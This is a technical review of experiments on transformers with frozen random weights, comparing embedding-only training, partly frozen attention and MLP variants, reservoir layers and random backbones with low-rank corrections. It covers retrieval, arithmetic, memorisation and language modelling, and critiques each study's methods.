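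Zhong and Andreas also write that the random transformers had much more concentrated activations on the two tasks they did badly on. For memorisation, this is true of the embeddings, but the difference is only 1.3 percentage points after two layers. For language modelling, the gap is clear after the last of the four layers, at 31.7% against 17.6%. But the concentration may be a result of poor performance rather than its cause, because a model that has learned less about language distinguishes fewer contexts.

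The most important missing measurement is the same table computed before training. Some of the concentration may have been there from the start, although the word "selection" implies that training moved the activations into a useful subspace. The parenthesis task, for example, has only three different input tokens, and the differences between three vectors span at most two dimensions. A direction with high variance also need not matter for the answer. Removing everything outside the top ten directions and measuring the accuracy again would test whether the computation takes place in those ten.

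### Representation collapse in deeper networks

Dong and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on depth. They trained random transformers on ten-digit addition and also measured how similar the vectors of different tokens become. They measured similarity as the covariance between last-layer vectors within a sequence, averaged over many sequences from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For comparison, they ran MixiT, whose fixed random attention they scaled so that signals persist through many layers.

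| Layers | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Addition, random transformer | 100% | – | 23.5% | 22.9% | – |
| Addition, MixiT | 100% | – | 100% | 100% | – |
| Covariance, random transformer | 0.0022 | 0.0145 | 0.0208 | 0.0195 | 0.0544 |
| Covariance, MixiT | 0.0009 | 0.0026 | 0.0021 | 0.0015 | 0.0010 |

At 8 and 16 layers, the random transformer scores slightly below Zhong and Andreas's weakest models, so it may have learned almost nothing about addition. As depth increases, the covariance rises to about nine times its two-layer value. It dips slightly between 8 and 16 layers, although Dong and colleagues describe the rise as steady.

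Random attention makes tokens alike because it averages over them, which cancels much of what differs between tokens but fully keeps what they share. In a rough calculation with untrained embeddings of width 1,024 and the 22 input tokens of an addition problem, each token starts with a vector of length 0.9. The first attention layer adds an average over all tokens so far. This average has a length of about 2.8 and is nearly the same at the last two positions, so the cosine between the vectors at those positions rises from about 0 to about 0.9. A second layer raises it to about 0.99.

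Embedding-only training can preserve more of each embedding's identity by increasing its norm. Every frozen layer normalises its input, so the size of what the layer adds doesn't depend on that norm. But the frozen layers' output then becomes small compared with the original embedding, and the model needs that output to compute anything.

If random transformers fail because they lack usable directions, widening them should help, and adding a layer should do no particular harm. If they fail because their tokens collapse, adding layers at a fixed width should make them fail at a task they solved with fewer layers, and better-scaled random weights should fix this. The addition results fit token collapse. The memorisation results fit a lack of usable directions better, because the random transformer failed with only two layers. The language modelling results fit both explanations, since the loss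 is already high with two layers and gets worse with four.

Dong and colleagues propose that collapse causes subspace selection, because as tokens become alike, they differ in fewer directions. Zhong and Andreas's measurements give this little support. If collapse produced the concentration, the share of the top ten directions should rise from layer to layer. Instead, it falls from the first layer to the second on all five tasks in two-layer random transformers, and it stays between 30 and 32% in the four-layer language model.

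The two measurements differ slightly, though. Principal component analysis subtracts the average vector first, so it misses anything that all tokens in all inputs share. Dong and colleagues' covariance may include that shared part, and it also depends on the vectors' lengths, which usually change with depth. Measuring both the cosine between tokens and the top-ten share in the same models would make the results much easier to compare.

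MixiT's success does not show that better scaling alone would make a deep random transformer work, because MixiT also has trained MLPs and value matrices. One could test this by rescaling the frozen weights of an eight-layer random transformer while still training only its embeddings and unembedding.

Earlier results suggest that depth does no harm if the normalisation parameters are trainable. Lu and colleagues trained only the output layer and normalisation parameters of frozen random transformers on ListOps, a task of evaluating nested operations such as the maximum of several digits. Accuracy was 16% with two layers and 35% with six. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they also trained the input layer and position vectors, and models with 12, 24 and 36 layers reached 61.7%, 64.0% and 65.7%. The larger models were also wider, but they clearly had not collapsed. Freezing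 the normalisation parameters of the 12-layer model lowered its accuracy to 55.0%.

### Random and pretrained interiors

A frozen interior can also come from a model already trained on something else. If that model outperforms a random one with the same architecture, the difference shows what the earlier training contributed. Lu and colleagues made this comparison with GPT-2. Their Bit Memory task is especially relevant because it requires retrieval. The model sees five strings of 1,000 bits, then sees one of them again with about half its bits hidden and has to restore the missing bits.

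The random version scored 75.8%, barely above the 75% a model would get by copying the visible bits and guessing the rest, so it had retrieved almost nothing. The pretrained version made no mistakes. However, retrieval didn't require the structure that GPT-2 had learned from text. When Lu and colleagues drew new random weights with the same mean and standard deviation in each layer as the pretrained model, the score rose to 100%, so the original random weights had failed because of their size.

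Scale doesn't fully explain the pretrained model's advantage. The same change raised accuracy on handwritten digits from 91.7% to 97.2%, close to the pretrained model's 98.0%. But on CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 56.5%, further below the pretrained model's 68.2%.

The learning rate matters too. Lu and colleagues used 0.001 for nearly all their tasks and concluded that a frozen pretrained model could match full training. Rothermel, Li and colleagues repeated four of the tasks in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (2021), tuning the learning rate separately for each kind of model. They also repaired the ListOps data, which had lost closing brackets and everything after the first 512 tokens.

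| Task | Frozen random | Frozen pretrained | Fully trained from random weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ListOps | 38.9% | 46.1% | 57.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 98.0% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.8% | 66.3% | 77.8% |
| CIFAR-10, one pixel at a time | 44.2% | 54.7% | 62.0% |

Pretraining still helped on all four tasks, but its advantage on handwritten digits shrank from 6.3 to 0.5 percentage points. Fully trained models did better than both frozen versions throughout. The frozen models had trainable normalisation parameters, as in Lu and colleagues' main experiments.

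Lu and colleagues also tested frozen random LSTMs, a control that Zhong and Andreas did not report. On the five-bit comparison that the frozen random transformer solved, the frozen LSTM scored 50.0%, no better than guessing, but their fully trained LSTM scored only 50.1%. LSTMs can certainly learn such a small task, so the training set-up was probably at fault, and the result is weak evidence about what freezing does to an LSTM. In the more useful image tests, a frozen LSTM with residual connections and position vectors matched the transformer on handwritten digits (92.5% against 91.7%) but not on CIFAR-10 (43.5% against 61.7%).

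Bektursun made the comparison with a much larger model, Google's open-weight language model Gemma 4 31B. He froze six layers from the middle of it and trained an interface around them. His control was the six-layer random transformer with a width of 5,376. One of the tasks was Rule 90, in which each cell in a row of bits becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. The table shows the share of wrong bits at length 30, where guessing would get half of them wrong.

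| Task | Frozen random, two runs | Frozen Gemma layers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Copying | 0.283 and 0.308 | 0.181 |
| Binary addition | 0.380 and 0.379 | 0.209 |
| Rule 90 | 0.474 and 0.493 | 0.252 |

On Rule 90, the random model's training loss never fell below the level of guessing in 50,000 training steps. A lack of trained parameters doesn't explain this, since its interface had 6.1 million. The test sequences were longer than those in training, but the random model also failed at 20 steps, the longest training length. There it got 46 to 49% of the bits wrong, while the Gemma layers made almost no mistakes.

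Associative recall, in which the model has to return the item paired with a given cue, is the task closest to Zhong and Andreas's retrieval. The frozen Gemma layers, with only 113,000 trained parameters around them, had an error of 0.05 at length 30. A small transformer with 6.36 million parameters, which Bektursun trained from scratch, had an error of 0.44. He describes this as indistinguishable from random-weight baselines but gives no associative-recall score for the frozen random model, so his results do not directly conflict with the perfect retrieval that Zhong and Andreas report.

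The failure of the fully trained transformer also shows how hard this set-up is. Small transformers learn retrieval easily under other conditions, so a random interior that failed here would not reveal much about random interiors in general. The two studies differ in almost every respect that matters:

| | Zhong and Andreas | Bektursun |
|---|---|---|
| Input | a separate trained vector for every token | a trained linear map from bits to vectors |
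| Random interior | 2 layers, width 1,024 | 6 layers, width 5,376 |
| Spread of initial attention scores | about 0.4 | about 2.2 |
| Training | 10,000 steps of 1,000 examples | 50,000 steps of 32 examples |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0003 |

The most important difference for retrieval may be how the input is embedded. When every token has its own vector, training can adjust each marker's vector until the frozen head matches it with the right query. A linear map uses the same weights for all bit patterns, so changing the vector for one pattern also changes others. This doesn't make retrieval impossible, since a suitably scaled random interior solved Lu and colleagues' Bit Memory task, which also had a linear input.

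The width of 5,376 isn't necessarily an advantage either. When the random weights have the default standard deviation of 0.02, each attention layer is about five times as strong as at width 1,024. Its heads already attend strongly to arbitrary tokens before training, and six such layers can quickly add enough to swamp the original embeddings. Zhong and Andreas also trained on about six times as many examples as Bektursun.

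Bektursun's largest gap between pretrained and random weights is on a simulated robot task that involves moving two cubes. A single frozen layer of pretrained Gemma succeeded 60% of the time, averaged over three very uneven runs, while the same layer with random weights succeeded 0.9% of the time. He calls this the paper's cleanest measurement of what pretraining contributes, but he notes elsewhere that Gemma doesn't divide its attention scores by the square root of the head dimension, so with random weights each head attends almost entirely to one arbitrary token. He rejects a random Gemma slice as a control on Rule 90 for this reason, and the same objection applies to the robot task. On a second robot task, random weights still reached 87%, compared with 97% for the pretrained layer.

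## Which internal parts need training for retrieval, arithmetic and storage?

Embedding-only training freezes the whole interior, so when a random transformer fails, it is hard to tell which frozen part caused the failure. Dong and colleagues, whose paper also circulates as *Attention Retrieves, MLP Memorizes*, froze one part at a time and trained the rest. Models whose attention could not respond to the input failed at retrieval but could still do addition. Freezing the MLPs reduced memorisation the most.

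### Three partly frozen models

Dong and colleagues started from Llama, the design of Meta's open-weight language models. It differs from GPT-2 mainly in its gated MLP and in how it encodes position: it rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position, so that attention scores depend on distance. Let the columns of $H$ be the token vectors, and let a superscript 0 mark weights that keep their random starting values. Each variant then changes one operation:

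$$\text{Frozen-QK:}\quad W_vH\;\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(W_k^0H)^\top(W_q^0H)}{\sqrt{d_a}}\right)$$
$$\text{Frozen-MLP:}\quad W_d^0\,\big[\sigma(W_g^0h)\odot W_u^0h\big]$$
$$\text{MixiT:}\quad W_vH\,\big(I+R-\bar R\big)$$

Softmax acts on each column, and the formulas omit the causal mask and the rotation.

Frozen-QK trains the value matrices, the MLPs and both embedding tables. Its attention pattern still depends on the input, because $H$ does. Frozen-MLP trains everything except the MLPs.

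MixiT, short for Mixing Transformer, has no queries or keys. Each head mixes positions with a fixed random matrix $R$ that doesn't depend on the tokens. Subtracting $\bar R$, which holds the average of each column of $R$, makes the weights for every position sum to one. All other weights are trained, including a vector for each position, because rotary position embeddings need queries and keys. The entries of $R$ have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{mn}$ for width $m$ and sequence length $n$. At width 512 and 33 tokens, that is about 0.008, so each position at first keeps its own vector and adds small positive or negative amounts of the others. Dong and colleagues prove that this scaling prevents representation collapse when width and depth grow in proportion.

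Frozen-QK, MixiT and Frozen-MLP all train weights inside each block, whereas a random transformer trains none. A Llama block has about $4m^2$ weights in attention and $12m^2$ in the MLP. Frozen-QK and MixiT train $14m^2$ weights per block, and Frozen-MLP trains $4m^2$.

| Task | Fully trained | Frozen-QK | Frozen-MLP | MixiT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Retrieval, up to 30 pairs | 100% | 97.0% | 100% | 11.2% |
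| $k$-hop retrieval, up to 16 hops | 99.99% | 96.7% | 99.9% | 48.6% |
| Ten-digit addition | 98.6% | 100% | – | 100% |
| Addition modulo 599 | 100% | 100% | – | 100% |
| Parenthesis balancing | 95.8% | 97.4% | – | 96.2% |
| Yelp reviews, positive or negative | 90.6% | 90.9% | – | 92.6% |
| Log perplexity, Wikitext (lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | – | 3.73 |
| Log perplexity, Fineweb-edu (lower is better) | 3.05 | 3.16 | – | 4.08 |
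| Memorisation, bits per trained parameter | 2.98 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 2.18 |

### Retrieval

MixiT's 11.2% on retrieval is slightly worse than naming a random value from the list, which would score about 13%. Its 48.6% on $k$-hop retrieval is weak evidence of any retrieval. With a four-letter alphabet, each hop leads back three positions on average, so 16 hops run past the start of the string from about half of its 100 positions. The right answer there is "does not exist", which a model can often guess from the position alone. The score must count every position, because 100 test strings with one answer each could not produce a score such as 99.99%.

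Frozen-QK, which keeps its query and key weights random, scored 97.0% and 96.7% on the same two tasks. So retrieval needs attention that responds to the input, but the query and key weights don't need training.

MixiT is an imperfect control for this conclusion because it also lacks softmax and can't focus as sharply on one position. Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025) provide a closer control in *Deconstructing Attention*. They trained language models with 500 million parameters, including a version that computed queries and keys from a fixed set of random vectors instead of the text. Its attention patterns still came from softmax and trained weights, but they were the same for every input. Average accuracy on seven language-understanding tasks fell from 51.9% to 48.0%, where guessing gives 39.9%. Accuracy fell much further, from 22.9% to 1.3%, on LAMBADA, where the model has to predict the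 last word of a passage from its wider context.

Another of their models computed the queries and keys in every layer from the original token embeddings. Its attention therefore depended on the text, but it scored only 3.3% on LAMBADA. Depending on the text is not enough, because an induction head also has to use what an earlier layer has stored about the previous token. Frozen-QK allows this because its frozen key weights act on each layer's current vectors. Not every layer needs this information, though, since accuracy on LAMBADA recovered to 22.0% when Xue and colleagues used fixed patterns in every other layer and ordinary attention in the rest.

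Retrieval is also easier for Frozen-QK than for the random transformer, whose embeddings must contain a separate pairing for every marker. In Frozen-QK, training can also set the first layer's value and output matrices. If their product undoes the second layer's frozen query and key matrices within the directions the head can read, the score becomes a plain similarity between two token vectors, and one solution works for all markers. This solution suits Dong and colleagues' lists, where each marker has the same token number when it reappears as the query. Their two-layer models have a width of 1,024 and four heads, so each head can read 256 directions, about twice the number of different markers.

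It is unknown whether training finds exactly this solution. Dong and colleagues plot one example in which each token attends to the previous one in the first layer, and the query attends to the right value in the second layer. They interpret this pattern as an induction head but don't report testing the model with it removed.

As the lists get longer, Frozen-QK loses accuracy sooner than the fully trained model and Frozen-MLP. It reached 97.0% on lists of up to 30 pairs, but a model with frozen queries and keys can do better. Zhong and Andreas's random transformer reached 100% on lists of that length with far fewer trained weights, though it was trained on ten million lists, while Frozen-QK had a fixed set of 40,000.

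Some of the differences may also be due to chance, since Dong and colleagues give only one figure per model. *State Space Attention* (2026) reports that the best of 24 training recipes for small transformers solved only six of twelve retrieval cases, and that no recipe solved any task with all three random seeds. The failed models often gave a plausible value regardless of the query. This variation between seeds makes a gap of three percentage points weak evidence, but not a gap of 86 points.

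### Addition

Modular addition requires very little from attention, because a fixed pattern can add the vectors of the two numbers and a trained MLP can turn the sum into the answer, as in the Pizza method. Dong and colleagues' version of the task is also harder to pass by memorising, because they trained on 11% of the possible pairs (40,000 of 358,801), whereas Zhong and Andreas used 95%. If the test pairs were new, a model that had memorised the training pairs and ignored the order of the two numbers would have got only about a tenth of the test pairs right.

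MixiT's attention weights are fixed, so it needs many heads to bring the right digits together in ten-digit addition. With 16 heads at width 512, it scored 34.7%, while the model that reached 100% had 64 heads and eight layers. More heads probably help because each one gives a position only one fixed weighted sum of the roughly 33 tokens in a problem. Sixteen different sums are in general too few to isolate a chosen token, but with 64, the trained value and output matrices can combine the sums so that the other tokens cancel. Scores on parenthesis balancing also rose with more heads, from 77.9% with four to 91.8% with 256. The number of heads made no difference on Yelp reviews, presumably because an overall impression of the words is enough for that task.

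Fixed mixing and trained MLPs are therefore sufficient for addition. Dong and colleagues give no addition results for Frozen-MLP, but the two-layer random transformer added perfectly with frozen MLPs, so the MLPs don't have to be trained. Unlike MixiT, however, that transformer had attention that trained embeddings can steer. Addition evidently works with either adaptable attention or adaptable MLPs, and the experiments do not show how well it would work with neither.

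*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) supports the idea that MLPs play a special role in performing addition when all weights can be trained. Models first learned simple abstract procedures, and then some or all of their weights were transferred to a model for a new task. For retrieval, transferring only the attention weights after training on one such procedure gave a result 80 percentage points better than transferring the whole model. For addition with reversed digits, transferring only the MLPs or the whole model worked better than transferring only attention.

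### Storage

Dong and colleagues tested memorisation with the same kind of random list as Zhong and Andreas, and used the same measure, bits recalled per trained parameter. Freezing the queries and keys reduced this by 24%, fixed mixing by 27%, and freezing the MLPs by 62%. One passage in the paper swaps the values for Frozen-QK and Frozen-MLP, but the table and conclusions both indicate that freezing the MLPs harmed memorisation most. Frozen-MLP also has far fewer trained parameters, so the total amount it stored fell by more than 62%.

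Trained queries and keys also contribute more than their number suggests. They add $2m^2$ weights to the $14m^2$ that Frozen-QK trains in each block, while the average rises from 2.25 to 2.98 bits. This amounts to about eight extra bits per added weight:

$$\frac{16\times2.98-14\times2.25}{2}\approx 8.1$$

The figure would be higher still if it counted the embedding tables. Dong and colleagues conclude that attention and MLPs work together, with attention helping to select what the MLPs have stored. But each model trained for only 10,000 steps at a single learning rate, so part of the gain may reflect faster learning instead of greater capacity. In a separate comparison with tuned settings, the fully trained model, Frozen-QK and MixiT all memorised the whole list. That comparison does not test capacity, because MixiT's best width was 1,024, which gave it more than ten weights per bit.

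*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports a similar division of labour in trained models, where the attention heads identify which memorised sequence the model is processing and the MLPs use that to predict the next token.

The MLPs' advantage may come mostly from their number of parameters. In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) trained language models without MLPs. Removing the MLPs from a 20-layer model raised its loss by 0.47, but also removed 72% of its parameters. They then compared the 20-layer attention-only model with a four-layer standard model that had the same number of parameters. The attention-only model's loss was only 0.006 higher in two of three pairs of runs. In the third pair it was lower, because the standard model's training had become unstable.

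The small remaining gap was in predictions that depend on stored knowledge. It was concentrated on tokens with little useful text before them, and it grew to 0.040 on web text rich in facts, within the range of 0.02 to 0.05 that Ndubuaku and colleagues had predicted. In the attention-only models, attention's output matrices kept gaining rank during training, as the MLPs' output matrices do in standard models. So attention can take over much of the storage if it has enough trainable weights. Frozen-MLP got no extra trainable weights, and its random MLPs kept adding their output to every vector.

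### Language modelling

Predicting ordinary text uses both retrieval and storage, and the models rank on it as the simpler tasks would suggest. Frozen-QK's perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) was 34% higher than the fully trained model's on Wikitext and 12% higher on Fineweb-edu, a collection of educational web pages. MixiT's perplexity was 2.6 times the fully trained model's on Wikitext and 2.8 times on Fineweb-edu.

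Dong and colleagues call Frozen-QK competitive, which is fair for Fineweb-edu but generous for Wikitext. Frozen-QK processed 24% more training examples per second on Fineweb-edu, so the gap would probably be somewhat smaller if the models had trained for the same amount of time instead of the same 40,000 steps. Dong and colleagues report no language-modelling result for Frozen-MLP, so we can't tell from these figures whether freezing the MLPs would do more harm than freezing the queries and keys.

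### What frozen queries and keys can represent

Dong and colleagues also present a theorem that one layer of Frozen-QK attention and MLP, with random frozen queries and keys, can approximate any continuous causal function on a compact domain (a closed and bounded set of inputs) as closely as desired. In a causal function, the output at each position depends only on the inputs up to that position.

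The proof treats each head as a random feature, a function of the input that the random draw has fixed:

$$g_i(H)=H\;\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(W_{k,i}^0H)^\top(W_{q,i}^0H)}{\sqrt{d_a}}\right),\qquad f(H)\approx\sum_i V_i\,g_i(H)$$

Training only has to choose the matrices $V_i$ that combine these features. Chulhee Yun and colleagues proved in 2020 that fully trained transformers can approximate all such functions. Dong and colleagues extend this result to random heads with a later theorem that lets randomly drawn features replace chosen ones if there are enough of them.

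The argument as written has a gap. The first position can attend only to itself, so every head returns that position's own vector. A weighted sum of heads is therefore linear in that vector and cannot approximate even the square of the input. The features also ignore the order of earlier tokens. Yun and colleagues' transformers avoid these problems because they have MLPs, position vectors and many layers.

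A one-layer result does hold if the layer has position vectors, a trained MLP and enough width to keep the outputs of many heads apart. Let $x_s$ be the vector at position $s$, including its position vector. At position $t$, a frozen head returns

$$r(v)=\frac{\sum_{s\le t}e^{v^\top x_s}\,x_s}{\sum_{s\le t}e^{v^\top x_s}},\qquad v=\frac{(W_k^0)^\top W_q^0\,x_t}{\sqrt{d_a}}$$

Each head has its own random $v$, so it weights the same tokens differently. With enough heads, the resulting averages determine all the $x_s$. The trained MLP computes the answer from these averages, and if it is wide enough, it can approximate any continuous function of them.

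In MixiT, the mixing weights are constants, so attention can only add up separate contributions from the tokens. Four short lists show why such a sum cannot retrieve:

| List | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---:|
| a 1 b 2 | a | 1 |
| b 1 a 2 | b | 1 |
| a 1 b 2 | b | 2 |
| b 1 a 2 | a | 2 |

Taken together, the top two rows have the same tokens in the same positions as the bottom two. A sum of separate contributions therefore gives each answer the same total score over the top two rows as over the bottom two. It can't score answer 1 higher than answer 2 in both top rows and lower in both bottom rows.

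Dong and colleagues conclude that MixiT cannot be a universal approximator. That is true of its attention alone, but MixiT also has trained, nonlinear MLPs. With enough heads and width, fixed mixing could bring the whole list to the last position in a form that an MLP can separate, and the MLP could then look up the answer. It would have to learn this lookup separately for every position where a marker can appear, whereas an attention head makes the same comparison at every position. MixiT therefore probably fails at retrieval because of how much it would have to learn, not because the task is strictly impossible for it.

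### From frozen parts to ordinary training

Dong and colleagues chose the settings for each task from a grid, which for the arithmetic and parenthesis tasks had 216 combinations of depth, width, number of heads, learning rate and batch size. The results therefore show what each kind of model can do under favourable settings, not that one frozen model with one set of settings would succeed at everything. Small differences in score also mean little. For example, the fully trained model scored 98.6% on addition, but it could in principle copy the Frozen-QK solution, so its lower score must come from training.

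Success with a frozen part also doesn't show that the part is unimportant when it is trained. *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry* (Gupta, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2026) found that keys usually came to vary in fewer directions as small language models trained, while attention became sharper. Repeatedly resetting the key matrix's singular values to their initial ones kept attention softer. Ordinary training thus uses the key weights to sharpen attention. In Frozen-QK, the same sharpness has to come from the vectors that enter the frozen matrices.

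How much a model relies on a part can also depend on how it was trained. In *Learning Less Is More*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two GPT-style models with 270 million parameters, one in the usual way and one with a lower learning rate early on for the upper layers' queries and keys. The models reached similar perplexities, 26.8 and 26.3 respectively. Setting the upper layers' queries and keys to zero raised the first model's perplexity by 146 and the second's by only 17.

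## What do random layers contribute among trained layers and adapters?

A transformer can also keep whole layers random and train the layers around them, or keep every weight matrix random and add a small trained correction to each. Both kinds of model often perform nearly as well as fully trained ones, but the random parts may contribute little, since in several of these experiments a smaller network made only of trained weights does about as well.

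### Frozen layers between trained ones

Shen and colleagues built the first reservoir transformers in 2020. They alternated trained layers (L) with frozen random layers (R), called reservoirs, starting from the middle, so a seven-layer encoder with two reservoirs has the order LLRLRLL. This worked better than the other placements they tried. The trained layer after each reservoir acts as its readout. Most of their reservoirs were complete transformer layers or MLPs without attention. They also tried recurrent and convolutional layers, which helped less consistently.

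Their main aim was to save training time, so they measured the area under the curve of validation performance:

$$\text{area}=\int_0^{T} q(t)\,dt$$

Here $q(t)$ is the score after $t$ hours, and $T$ is long enough for every model in the comparison to converge. Reservoir transformers mostly beat ordinary ones on this measure. But a frozen layer can increase the area by making each training step faster, so we can't tell from this measure whether random layers improve the computation.

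Adding frozen layers while holding the number of trained layers constant is more revealing. The table gives the best validation BLEU for translation, with two frozen layers added for German–English and four for English–German.

| Task | Trained encoder layers | Nothing added | Frozen transformer layers added | Frozen MLPs added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| German–English | 6 | 34.52 | 34.80 | 34.56 |
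| German–English | 8 | 34.59 | 34.70 | 34.66 |
| German–English | 10 | 34.56 | 34.78 | 34.76 |
| English–German | 12 | 24.46 | 24.50 | 24.65 |

The random layers add at most 0.28 BLEU, and scores vary by up to 0.16 between seeds, so nearly all of the performance comes from the trained layers. Still, adding two trained layers to six gained only 0.07 BLEU on German–English, less than adding two frozen transformer layers did. Random layers add depth without the risk of overfitting, which probably limited the gain from the extra trained layers, since the training set has only 129,000 sentence pairs and twelve trained layers scored lower than six.

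The time savings are larger. A 24-layer English–German encoder with four frozen MLPs reached its best score in 12.6 hours, while the fully trained encoder took 17.6 hours. The encoder with frozen MLPs also scored slightly higher (24.93 against 24.69).

Across eight matched pairs of models, frozen transformer layers had better best validation scores than frozen MLPs in four pairs and worse ones in the other four. These scores don't support Shen and colleagues' conclusion that attention, if a layer has it, should be learned, which they drew because the frozen MLPs seemed to work best overall. Frozen-QK's success at retrieval is further evidence that attention can work with random queries and keys.

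The results also held outside translation. In character-level language modelling on Wikipedia text, reservoir models did better at every depth except 64 layers. RoBERTa, a model that predicts hidden words in text, reached similar perplexity with and without reservoir layers. The reservoir versions did better after fine-tuning on two language-understanding tasks.

In another experiment, Shen and colleagues gave the layers below the frozen ones a learned estimate of the gradients instead of passing exact gradients back through the frozen layers. The eight-layer German–English model still scored 34.75, compared with 34.80 for exact gradients. The layers below evidently did not need to adapt closely to the particular random weights above them, whereas the embeddings in a random transformer have to fit its random weights.

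One result seems to show that the random layers themselves contribute. Shen and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to read grammatical properties from each layer of a 12-layer RoBERTa. Probes for the top-level phrases of a sentence were right 52.7% of the time after trained layer 6, 70.4% after frozen layer 7 and 48.4% after trained layer 8. In the ordinary model, they were right 40.7% of the time after layer 7. Shen and colleagues infer that completely random layers can represent linguistic phenomena. But layer 7's input has passed through six layers, four of them trained, and may already contain the information in a less accessible form. Random attention also mixes information across positions, which could make properties of the whole sentence easier to read from a single vector. Probes for sentence length show the same pattern, with 74.6%, 85.8% and 71.7% after the same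 three layers.

### A random backbone with low-rank corrections

Hazan and colleagues froze every weight matrix of the backbone at random values and added a trained correction in each layer they adapted:

$$h_{\text{out}}=\beta\,W_{\text{seed}}\,h_{\text{in}}+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA\,h_{\text{in}}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{seed}}$ is random and fixed. The matrix $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ turns these into a correction to the output. The correction therefore has rank at most $r$, so it depends on at most $r$ directions of the input. For a square $W_{\text{seed}}$ of width 1,024 and $r=8$, the correction has 16,384 trained weights, 1.6% of the number of weights in $W_{\text{seed}}$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction, and $\beta$ is a trained scale for the random part. Training normally starts with $B=0$ and $\beta=1$, so at first the output comes entirely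 from the random part.

This is the same construction as LoRA, a common way to fine-tune language models, except that LoRA's frozen matrices normally come from a pretrained model. Anyone with the random seed can regenerate the backbone, so a finished model can be distributed as a seed and its trained weights.

| Task | Network | Rank | Parameters trained | With corrections | Comparison model |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
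| Handwritten digits, accuracy | four hidden layers | 8 | 3.7% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| Deaths in intensive care, AUROC | recurrent | 1 | 3.7% | 0.832 | 0.836 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | convolutional | 16 | 38.3% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Activity against HIV, AUROC | graph network | 16 | 10.9% | 0.756 | 0.776 |
| Subject of a paper, accuracy | graph network | 32 | 35.6% | 70.1% | 71.9% |
| Simulated robot, prediction error | small transformer | 32 | 37.5% | 0.0271 | 0.0272 |
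| Film reviews, accuracy | small transformer | 8 | 0.5% | 85.1% | 85.7% |
| 102 kinds of flower, accuracy | vision transformer | 16 | 4.0% | 54.3% | 96.8% |

AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The comparison models are fully trained, and the one for flowers was pretrained on a large image collection.

Hazan and colleagues report that random backbones recover 96 to 100% of fully trained performance. But their figure for the flower task comes from a model that started from pretrained weights and reached 94.5% accuracy, compared with 54.3% for a fully random backbone. They also call the film-review backbone pretrained in one place, although the model they describe is too small to hold the pretrained network's weights.

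The intensive-care result is weak evidence about the random backbone, because the task needs only a tiny network. The corrected model has 3,482 trained parameters. A fully trained network with only 2,210 parameters scored 0.831, practically the same.

Hazan and colleagues trained the language models on WikiText-103 with rank-8 corrections. They report the share of trained weights inside the layers, but they also trained the token embeddings, which are much larger than the corrections. The third column includes the embeddings.

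| Model | Interior weights trained | All weights trained | Loss with corrections | Loss, fully trained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3M | 7.7% | 87% | 5.64 | 5.01 |
| 30M | 1.4% | 41% | 4.68 | 3.76 |
| 300M | 0.5% | 11% | 4.19 | 3.25 |
| 600M | 0.4% | 6.6% | 4.06 | 3.19 |
| 900M | 0.3% | 4.7% | 3.95 | 3.16 |

At 900M, the difference of 0.79 means that the corrected model's perplexity is 2.2 times the fully trained model's. Hazan and colleagues emphasise that the gap narrows from 0.94 at 300M, but it had grown from 0.63 at 3M. All models trained on about 141 million tokens, far too few for the largest ones. The fully trained model improved by only 0.10 between 300M and 900M, so the gap may be narrowing mainly because that model had too little data.

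They also call the random backbone a "computational amplifier", because the 900M model with corrections did much better than a fully trained 3M model. They treat the two as having similar numbers of trained parameters, but with embeddings included, the 900M model trains 56.9 million and the 3M model 2.4 million. The fully trained 30M model is a fairer comparison. It reached a lower loss than the 900M model (3.76 versus 3.95) with about half as many trained parameters.

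Hazan and colleagues do not report results for a language model with only trained embeddings and no corrections, which would be a random transformer. At 900M parameters, raising the rank of the corrections from 1 to 8 lowered the loss from 4.16 to 3.95, but without a rank-0 result we can't tell how much the corrections add in total.

Better settings might close part of the gap. At 300M and rank 32, dividing $\alpha$ by $\sqrt r$ instead of $r$ lowered validation perplexity from 159.8 to 113.9.

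### Does training use the backbone?

$\beta$ stayed positive wherever the backbone was fixed, which Hazan and colleagues take as evidence that training uses the backbone. The typical value of $\beta$ was 0.92 in the language models, 0.99 in the vision transformers and 0.48 in the small transformer for the simulated robot.

The vision transformers' value is almost meaningless, because $\beta$ could not have reached zero. Their optimiser, AdamW, changes a parameter by at most roughly the learning rate in each step. With 2,040 training images and the reported settings, training could have lowered $\beta$ by only about 0.5.

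In the language models, $\beta$ had time to reach zero. But AdamW also shrinks parameters slightly at every step, and that shrinkage alone would take $\beta$ from 1 to about 0.84 if Hazan and colleagues applied it to $\beta$. A final value of 0.92 is therefore weak evidence that the random weights are useful, and it concerns only the attention matrices. The parameter counts show that the MLPs, which hold two thirds of the largest model's interior weights, had neither a scale nor a correction.

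The robot model is more informative. Training halved $\beta$ when the backbone was fixed, but brought it below 0.001 when Hazan and colleagues drew a new backbone at the start of every epoch. Training could therefore have removed the fixed backbone, but it did not. But a positive $\beta$ doesn't show that the backbone computes anything useful. If $W_{\text{seed}}$ were the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, $\beta$ would also stay positive wherever the next layer depended on that input.

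**Resampling.** The researchers made the same change with handwritten digits, using three schedules:

| Backbone | Rank 2 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed | 92.6% | 95.5% | 96.8% |
| New every epoch | 68.0% | 89.0% | 95.5% |
| Two different ones per update | 42.5% | 54.9% | 91.2% |
| Four different ones per batch | 41.5% | 47.7% | 56.3% |

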